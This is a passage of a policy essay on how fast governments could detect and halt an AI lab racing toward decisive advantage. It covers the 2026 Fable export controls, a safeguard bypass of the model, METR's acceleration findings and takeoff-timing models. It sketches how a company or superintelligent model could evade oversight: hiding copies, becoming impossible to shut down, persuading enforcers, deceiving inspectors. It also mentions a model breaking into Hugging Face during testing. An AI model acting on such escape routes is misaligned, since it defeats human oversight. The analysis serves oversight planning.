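Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The order barred only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the company switched off both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable off the market for Americans too. An official's remark in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports that reading. He said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own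 defences.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had seen the bypass find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that no safeguard is perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

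Fox Business described a much more serious failure, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model through Fable. If so, the public had access to abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

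More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it removed all the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards. News Arena India reported that in one experiment Fable 5 completed only three of 12 tasks that would have been routine before. Officials got the safer product they wanted without owning any of Anthropic or writing its code.

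The order also disrupted American allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Just Security pointed out that Washington had made Anthropic cut off allied governments, which is what the memorandum of 5 June was supposed to prevent any supplier from doing to the United States.

### Approval without an order

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter. On 26 June it introduced the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of what happened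 to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

When Congress then asked for an explanation, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, testified on 14 July that the controls on Anthropic had been a step towards objective standards for the whole government, as Swift reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

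In August, the administration finished the review framework that Executive Order 14409 required. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but planned to reveal the details only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller labs were unhappy, and critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) said the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy may make the tests harder to cheat, but it also means that a company cannot easily show it was treated worse than a competitor.

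In late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face, Trump said he was considering controls on AI but also had to keep the country ahead of China, according to Sinkewicz's *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins during their own tests.

The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September was much gentler than the June directive. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by each company's board (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that Congress might later turn the accord into law. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial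 intelligence" in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The accord could cover more of a company's work than a ban on release, because auditors and boards can examine models that nobody outside has seen. But it leaves enforcement largely to the companies.

In October the White House set up its Super Intelligence Force, with Emil Michael as a vice chair responsible for relations with the labs and their incident reporting. The day after its first full meeting, he told the news site The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account of the June episode, in which Anthropic refused to pull back a model that the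 government knew people could misuse and was under export controls within two hours. Michael also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

Michael cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, which is odd because the government lifted most of them in 2000.

He was also sceptical of companies that say they might do something dangerous and ask the government to stop them so that their rivals do not get there first. Amodei had called for a general slowdown the month before. A company that wanted the state's consent to use its lead would be making a similar request, and the official in charge of relations with the labs already seems to distrust such requests.

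### Caution, licensing or punishment

The administration says it acted cautiously in an emergency. The timing fits that explanation fairly well, since officials said in June that they needed a few weeks to strengthen their defences, and they lifted the controls after 18 days. Some critics partly agree. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against the Mythos models, and Transformer says that private companies should not decide alone what risks society must bear.

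The choice of target is harder to explain. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it baffling that the administration would cut off close allies from Anthropic's models while loosening controls on advanced chips for China.

Many critics say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the voluntary review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute, which rarely agree, reach nearly the same conclusion. Cato's Londoño thinks the arrangement may be worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, because that agency at least follows an established process, judges specific risks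 on technical grounds and answers to Congress. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly let his own party use a powerful model before an election and keep it from his opponents. Both organizations want Congress to write the rules. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence for this reading. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and had broken no rules, yet it waited 12 days for permission that the law did not require. It seems fair to call this licensing, at least for public releases by companies that officials are already watching.

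Others suspect that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Just Security reported such speculation soon after the June directive, and Judge Lin's ruling gives it some support. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", although her ruling was about the Pentagon's label, not the export controls. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, instead blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for bringing the controls on his own company.

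A desire to punish Anthropic explains the label better than it explains the events of June. If officials had only wanted to hurt the company, they would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI two weeks later, or to let Fable return while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. But the old quarrel probably made them less patient. Officials told Fox Business that the calls of 12 June had left them with little trust in Anthropic, and that the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. OpenAI showed officials its plans before its launch and received a request rather than controls. A company near a decisive strategic advantage might also get more time if the government trusted it, regardless of what its technology could do.

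### How much carries over to a decisive advantage

The US administration had promised not to license AI, but in 2026 it imposed unprecedented controls on Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called this the most significant government intrusion ever into an AI company's operations. Nobody planning a private exit can now safely assume that a government that dislikes regulation won't intervene.

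Anthropic's obedience is weaker evidence of how a company near decisive strategic advantage would act. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, had hundreds of millions of users, and could expect to get its models back. A company that believed it was months from being able to dominate the world would have more to gain by refusing. Officials also relied on Anthropic to switch the models off, so the episode is little evidence of how they would stop a company that refused to cooperate.

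Amazon could test Fable 5 and warn the White House because the model was already public. No customer could give such a warning about a model that a company kept internal. The June directive also left much of Anthropic's internal work unrestricted, since American staff could keep using both models for research. Chatham House observes that restricting a model just before its release does not slow frontier development. As far as outsiders can tell, the 18 days hurt Anthropic's customer base and finances more than its technical lead.

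Officials were worried about hacking, a danger they understood and could hope to reduce by fixing software. They had no reason to think that Anthropic was about to become more powerful than the state. The country also lost little while Fable was off, because OpenAI's models were nearly as capable. If one company were far ahead, switching off its best model might look to officials like giving China the lead, and they might prefer to take over the company.

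The February ultimatum may be a better guide to how the government would treat a company nearing decisive strategic advantage, because it began with the government wanting to use Claude. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate, then settled for excluding it when other suppliers were available. If no other model could have replaced Claude, Hegseth would have had far more reason to carry out the threat.

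## Whether a government would notice and act in time

The US government took Fable 5 off the market in only three days, but it was a public model, and Amazon had warned officials about it. A company attempting a private exit would keep its best model to itself. People who expect a government takeover and people who expect a company to stay in charge disagree mainly about whether officials would see the danger soon enough. Both groups can agree that officials would want to act if they saw it, and that they would have the means.

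### The timing condition

Suppose the clock starts at the first sign, when evidence of a dangerous lead exists somewhere, even if only in the company's own test results. The exit is finished once the government can no longer prevent or undo it. The exit stays private only if

time to finish the exit < time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out

To stop a company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a government must notice, decide and act before the company finishes. Suppose the company needs 20 weeks, and officials take 16 weeks to notice, two to decide and one to carry out their decision. They would stop the company with a week to spare. If the company hid its progress for another two weeks, it would finish a week before they acted.

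Each government has its own reaction time, and the company has to beat the fastest one that is able to stop it.

### What officials can learn about a hidden model

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, studied how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency. In one scenario, a company's AI assistants have already made its research two to three times faster, and a new model seems to make it ten times faster. The company uses the new model to automate much of its research, and within a few days to a few months the AI far surpasses the best human scientists. Some employees are worried but do not know whom to contact in government or whether anyone would take them seriously.

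Wasil and colleagues found several gaps in what officials could see at the time. Companies could choose whether to let government testers examine their internal models. No agency regularly interviewed the companies' researchers, who are often the first to notice a new ability. Wasil's team proposed monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline staffed by people who could recognize an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants.

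Officials lost some of the information they had in 2024 when Trump rescinded Biden's reporting rules for AI companies, through which the government had also learned where the largest computing clusters were. Just Security points out that these rules were designed to reveal the same risks Trump's administration was reacting to by June 2026.

A California law passed in 2025 fills part of the gap. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also protects employees who report such dangers. The law is one of the few American rules that directly concern unreleased models, but companies write the summaries themselves, and a very fast takeoff could begin and end between two of them.

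Federal testing is more expert but begins later. The tests are voluntary and take place shortly before release, so a company that never plans a release has nothing to submit. Tests can also miss problems. A person close to Anthropic said the government tested Fable 5 before its launch. If so, the testers did not find the bypass that Amazon later reported. In an essay on 10 June, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers. One was automated research that could speed up the other three, which is close to what officials would need to know about a private exit.

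Intelligence agencies can fill few of these gaps, because software improvements leave little trace outside a lab and American agencies face limits on spying on American companies. They may learn about a domestic lab's progress from what foreign spies say about it.

### Assessors inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has had the best view of any outsider into a lab's internal progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

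METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Results on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

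METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this finding on 5 November, 113 days later. The delay did no obvious harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The 113 days are only a rough measure of detection time. METR's staff knew what they had found before they published it, and in an emergency they could have called an official. But Anthropic had invited them in, and a company with something to hide would probably have kept its secret for longer.

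The company's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read a private version, in which the company added that the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. An official who relied on the public version would not have known that the company thought a factor above two was plausible.

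Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but officials who wanted to check METR's judgement would need to see the unredacted version.

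In October Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like that of employees, so that outsiders would understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

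*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. The last objection is the most serious here, since a company nearing decisive strategic advantage could end the assessors' access just before the critical months. But losing access would itself be a warning, provided that someone in government was ready to treat it as one.

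METR has remained critical despite social ties. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had overlooked that research might speed up substantially before AI could fully automate it. Six months later, METR found signs of such a speedup.

### How AI research could speed itself up

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. New chips need factories and machine tools, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Better software needs neither, so a speed-up driven by software alone could be the fastest of the three and the hardest to notice.

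AI would speed up its own development roughly as follows. A researcher thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on many chips and uses the result to choose what to try next. AI would first take over the coding, but the gain would be limited because experiments would still have to wait for chips. AI would then get better at choosing promising directions, picking the right experiments and learning more from each, which researchers call taste. This would produce more progress from the same chips, and some of that progress would go into a model with better taste.

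The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides this process into three stages. In the first, AI advances to an automated coder, which could replace a lab's entire coding staff. In the second, it advances to a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the human researchers obsolete as well. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of ways to improve.

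Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Let *T* be the time that AI takes to double the speed of software research once, and let each later doubling take *b* times as long as the one before. Then

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose *T* is six months. If *b* is 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months, and even an endless series would take only 20 months. If *b* is 1.2, the same five doublings take about 45 months. A fairly small difference in *b* could therefore decide whether a government had time to pass a law.

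In the median case of the December 2025 model, *b* was 1.2 if AI improved only through better taste. It was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Takeoff would be somewhat faster than in this taste-only case, because the lab would also be buying more chips and automating more of its coding.

A shortage of chips for experiments is the most obvious thing that could slow the process. Labs could respond by choosing research that needs fewer experiments, which would suit a company with millions of AI workers. They might also run short of useful training data, or find that AI systems that excel at benchmarks are poor at open-ended research.

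### How long a takeoff might last

In another Forethought paper from 2025, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They assumed that AI can already do all the research, and their estimates depend mainly on past trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance.

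In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance in less than three. That leaves a 40% chance that it would take three years or more, which would give a government more time to notice and act.

METR's findings changed the group's forecasts abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

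Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A simple projection of how much faster employees say AI makes them puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028. The full model, limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also relied more on METR's report than on any other source, so their forecasts share its uncertainty about one company's benchmarks.

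Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual course in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world overnight, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it a little more slowly. People would use the weaker systems throughout the economy, which would already be changing quickly when the stronger ones arrived. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

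If the world economy doubled in four years, it would grow by about 19% a year, several times its fastest growth so far, and any government would notice. A company would also find it hard to leap ahead, because its competitors would have nearly as good systems and a great deal of money.

By 2026 Christiano himself expected much faster change. In an interview that November, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If he is right about the timing, the years of extraordinary growth will not come before a takeover, and officials will get no warning from economic statistics.

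Part of the gradual picture has held up better, since Anthropic's Mythos did not stay unique for long. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its hacking abilities by early May. Competitors this close make it harder for one company to gain a decisive lead. Officials can also use competitors' models to estimate roughly what the leader can do, but this only covers what companies have released.

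### How quickly governments have reacted

The US government's recent responses to AI companies have taken anywhere from days to more than a year.

| First public sign | Decision | Time to decide | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | 334 days | Up to 90 days for the first reporting duties |
| Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | Trump's executive order, 2 June 2026 | One to two months | About two months to finish the review framework |
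| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 26 February 2026 | Supply-chain label, 3 March 2026 | 5 days | 180 days allowed for removing its products |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Export-control directive, 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Same day |

The two fast decisions each concerned one company and used an existing law. The slow ones created a new system for a whole industry, so agencies had to agree among themselves and hear from the companies. Officials had also been thinking about dangerous hacking models for two months when Fable 5 appeared, whereas ChatGPT surprised almost everyone.

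Small delays could matter a great deal in a short takeoff. When Axios reported on the White House's early plans in May, officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and people involved in the talks expected an agreement within weeks at most. Trump then called off the signing after a few phone calls, which delayed the policy by 12 days. That delay was trivial for a policy meant to last for years, but it would take up 40% of a one-month takeoff.

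The table measures each response time from a public event. Anthropic had trained Mythos and Fable 5 and used them internally before it announced them, so the table understates how long the government took to respond after the models first existed.

### Three takeoffs compared

The next table adds 113 days to the reaction times above, to allow for the difficulty of noticing a hidden model. This is the time between Anthropic's July models and METR's published warning. The table assumes that the first sign appears when takeoff begins, and that the company completes its exit as soon as takeoff ends. The last row also assumes that a secure government project takes three years to build, which is a guess, although Harris and Harris expect such a project to take years.

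| Government response | Total reaction time | One-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop, public model | 3 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Order to stop, hidden model | 116 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| New review system at the pace of 2026, hidden model | About 8 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| New reporting rules at the pace of 2023, hidden model | About 18 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
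| Secure government project, hidden model | About 40 months | Too late | Too late | In time |

Even a slow government has time to do almost anything it wants in a five-year takeoff, but in a one-month takeoff it can act only if it is already watching. If an order takes three days, officials would have to notice a hidden model in less than 27 days to stop it within the month. That is about four times as fast as in the METR example.

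The one-year case is the most finely balanced. The government can stop the company but then has about eight months of the original year left to decide what should happen next.

Detection accounts for 113 of the 116 days that a stop order against a hidden model would take. One well-placed inspector might therefore save months, whereas halving the time officials take to decide would hardly help. A company could escape such an order only if its takeoff lasted less than about four months. This is unlikely on Lifland's December 2025 estimates, since he gave only a 30% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year.

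However, in the same model, takeoff tended to be faster when superhuman coding arrived early. When the AI Futures Project looked only at simulations in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027, the share with *b* below 0.7 rose from 17% to 35%. If the group's new forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is right, its older estimates of takeoff speed are probably too low.

The example may also be too generous to the company. METR has already reported publicly that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and by most forecasts the decisive stage of takeoff has not begun. Officials have therefore had an early first sign, at least about Anthropic. A different lab that gave outsiders no access could still surprise them.

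### Blunt orders and competent direction

The three-day figure applies to an order to stop selling a product. The June directive let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models for research, so it would not have slowed a company pursuing a decisive advantage through internal work. Officials could write an order to halt internal research just as quickly, but they would need some way to tell whether the company's chips were idle.

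Wasil and colleagues suggest that in the first 48 hours after detecting an intelligence explosion, the government should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. A letter might be enough to halt development if the company cooperates. Securing the weights against a capable foreign state could take far longer than 48 hours unless someone had prepared for it.

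Still, a crude order can give officials time to keep working on the better but slower responses in the table, because the company makes no progress while the order holds. A government that stopped a company after 116 days could spend the next year designing a competent system of oversight, even if the takeoff would otherwise have taken only six months.

A halt order works only while the government is willing to keep it in place. Officials lifted the June controls after 18 days, when dozens of security experts were complaining and competitors were selling similar models. A halt lasting a year would harm the country much more, especially if China were close behind.

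### Acting before the first sign

Governments can decide in advance what evidence, short of proof, would trigger an intervention, who would order it and which staff would carry it out. Wasil and colleagues recommend setting such triggers and holding regular drills, and note that the federal government's National Preparedness Report left out risks from AI. A good plan could reduce the time to decide from months to hours.

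Officials have had warnings. Amodei wrote on 10 June 2026 that the country needed to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" before the risks compounded. Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project, one day after Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies.

But officials' expectations depend on forecasts, which have changed a good deal. The model behind *AI 2027*, from April 2025, put superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. Its replacement in December 2025 moved the median to about 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group settled on 2027 for the more advanced superhuman researcher. The forecasters were right to revise their estimates as evidence came in, but a politician who disliked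 regulation could use almost every revision as a reason to wait.

Triggers based on measurements would be steadier than those based on predicted dates. For example, a government might agree to send inspectors whenever AI tripled the speed of a lab's research. Even this trigger would be hard to apply now, because METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from about 1.3 to three times its old rate. Officials would have to accept some false alarms, each of which could cost a leading company billions of dollars.

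### The exit takes time as well

In the worked example, the company finishes as soon as takeoff ends, which is unrealistic for most of the plans that people recommend. Installing defences around the world, or persuading competitors to pause, would take months and reveal much of what the company had built.

Suppose takeoff lasts one month and the peaceful work that follows lasts six. The company now needs seven months, so an order issued after 116 days would arrive in time. The government would probably hear about the project sooner than that, because the company would be asking outsiders for help.

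A company could save time by using force or sabotage to stop its competitors, or by first making itself impossible to shut down and only then beginning the peaceful work. Either would leave the state less time to intervene. The companies most willing to act without consent would therefore be the hardest to stop in time. A careful company that relied on persuasion would almost certainly give officials time to intervene.

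Officials might also issue an order in time but be unable to enforce it. After a one-month takeoff, a company with superintelligence might be able to hide copies of its model, find flaws in the order or persuade the people responsible for carrying it out not to. The 116-day order would not stop a company that could do these things, even if the company still had months of work left.

### AI on the government's side

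Officials could also use AI to react faster. It could search a lab's records for unusual training runs, compare the company's reports with its electricity use, and draft orders and legal arguments within minutes. AI might also run hundreds of simulated crises to test a plan before anyone needed it.

AI would speed up some parts of the process more than others. If analysis took up 60 of the 113 days of detection and AI made it ten times as fast, detection would still take 59 days, which is too slow for a one-month takeoff. Most of that time would go to getting access, interviewing people and agreeing on what to publish, which AI would shorten much less. Congress and the courts would also still work at human speed unless they handed over decisions that many people would not want a machine to make.

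The company would also have the advantage of using its newest model while officials used one it had already released. In a fast takeoff, a model even a few weeks newer might be much more capable.

METR's assessment is an early example of how inspectors could come to depend on the company they inspect. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its AI for free, mostly to analyse data. This was probably harmless in 2026. If inspectors relied on a much more capable model to examine the company that made it, they would first have to make sure the model was not helping the company deceive them.

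## What a rival state could do to a foreign company

A foreign government cannot send inspectors into an American lab or order it to switch off a model. But it might learn about a dangerous model before the American government does, because its spies do not need the company's permission to gather information. A rival with good sources inside a company could react within days to something that American officials might take months to notice.

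### Stealing the model

The easiest way for a rival to end a company's lead is to copy its best model. In a 2024 study for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection for model weights, from defences that stop amateurs to defences against the most capable states. They found 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs had just finished the second level and were working on the third, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes even the top level only as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's best state hackers.

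It is unclear whether any state has stolen frontier weights. Insiders told Harris and Harris that it happened regularly, and one researcher said people at his lab joked about being the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything they did. None of the public cases Harris and Harris cite involves model weights. The most worrying is the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key, which gave Chinese state-backed hackers access to sensitive data on the company's cloud servers. Frontier labs keep much of their work on similar servers.

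A state that steals a model faces limited consequences, because governments rarely treat espionage as an act of war. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions against AI developers that had stolen intellectual property, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Such sanctions would hurt the thief, but it would still have the model.

A rival can also copy some of a model's skills without breaking in. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax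 moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has achieved. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires advanced chips. If a company attempted a private exit, outsiders would never see the hidden model's answers, so a rival would have to steal the weights instead of distilling the model.

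### How quickly a stolen lead grows back

Stolen weights would give a rival the company's best model but not its chips, or the research that leads to the next model. Let *v* be the rival's pace of progress after the theft, as a fraction of the company's. The two are level on the day of the theft, and *t* months later

rival's lag in months = (1 − *v*) × *t*

| Rival's pace compared with the company's | Time for the company to rebuild a six-month lead |
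|---|---|
| 90% | 5 years |
| 75% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 25% | 8 months |

One theft could delay a private exit by most of a year, even if the rival is much slower, and a spy who stays in place can steal the next model too. The formula overstates the thief's gain in one respect, because it assumes that the rival can make full use of the stolen model immediately.

The rival's pace would depend partly on whether it also learned how the company built the model. RAND researchers found in a follow-up study that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation.

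### Recruiting and pressing the staff

A rival state that wants an AI company's methods has good reason to approach the company's staff. Harris and Harris write that the Chinese Communist Party is known to use people, including American citizens, as sources if they have family or financial ties to mainland China. An intelligence officer may be able to recruit a researcher through an implied threat to their parents in Shanghai, without offering money.

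Recruitment can also be simple. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole AI trade secrets by copying hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. His job gave him access to the files, so he did not have to hack anything.

Finding and winning over a useful employee usually takes a long time, so this method favours a state that started years before takeoff and would be little help to one that became alarmed a month ago. Besides copying files, an insider could report what the company plans to do with its lead, or damage its work when ordered to.

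### Minerals, chips and markets

Economic pressure on the lab itself might achieve little. The Next Web reports that Chinese officials have drafted plans to sanction American AI companies or put them on a restricted list if Washington acts first. But Anthropic does no business in China, so these measures would barely affect it. Chipmakers that want Chinese customers are easier to hurt, and they could complain to the White House.

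China has more leverage over the host government. In June 2026 it put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a blacklist. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. The best evidence that such pressure works is from October 2025, when China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two countries agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

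That was a concession about trade, and a government might be much less willing to give up a technology that could decide the balance of power. Embargoes are also slow. American data centres rely on Chinese components, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so cutting off either would delay new data centres. But a lab could keep using the chips it already had, which might be enough for a takeoff lasting months. To stop the supply of chips from Taiwan, China would probably have to blockade or invade the island, and either could start the war it was trying to avoid.

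### How Beijing responded to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the closest test so far of how China reacts to a private American model that it fears. China first asked for access. A representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and the company refused on the spot, according to a New York Times report relayed in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. By August, Chinese officials privately saw Mythos as a possible cyber weapon and resented that they could not use it even for ordinary work, according to The Next Web.

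China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, then publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chinese officials also met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to Chinese models as a defensive measure, according to Zafar (2026) in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*.

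Some of the fear is about the company rather than its home country. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a widely shared blog post that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for the government, but his post suggests that a promise of independence from Washington would not reassure everyone in China.

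None of these accounts mentions sabotage, although successful sabotage would probably be secret. China's apparent restraint is only weak evidence of how it would treat a company near a decisive strategic advantage, because OpenAI matched Mythos within weeks and nobody thought either model could defeat a great power.

### Asking the host government to act

A rival can also demand that the host government restrain the company, open it to inspection or share its technology. Such demands are easy to make but tend to produce little. When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. Washington would probably respond much the same way to a Chinese demand to halt an American lab, unless Beijing had something valuable to trade.

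A demand could be far more effective if Chinese spies knew about a hidden model and American officials did not. Beijing could tell those officials about the model, and the US government might then stop the company within days, which would spare China the risks of an attack. The risk for China is that Washington might instead take over the model and use it.

### Covert sabotage

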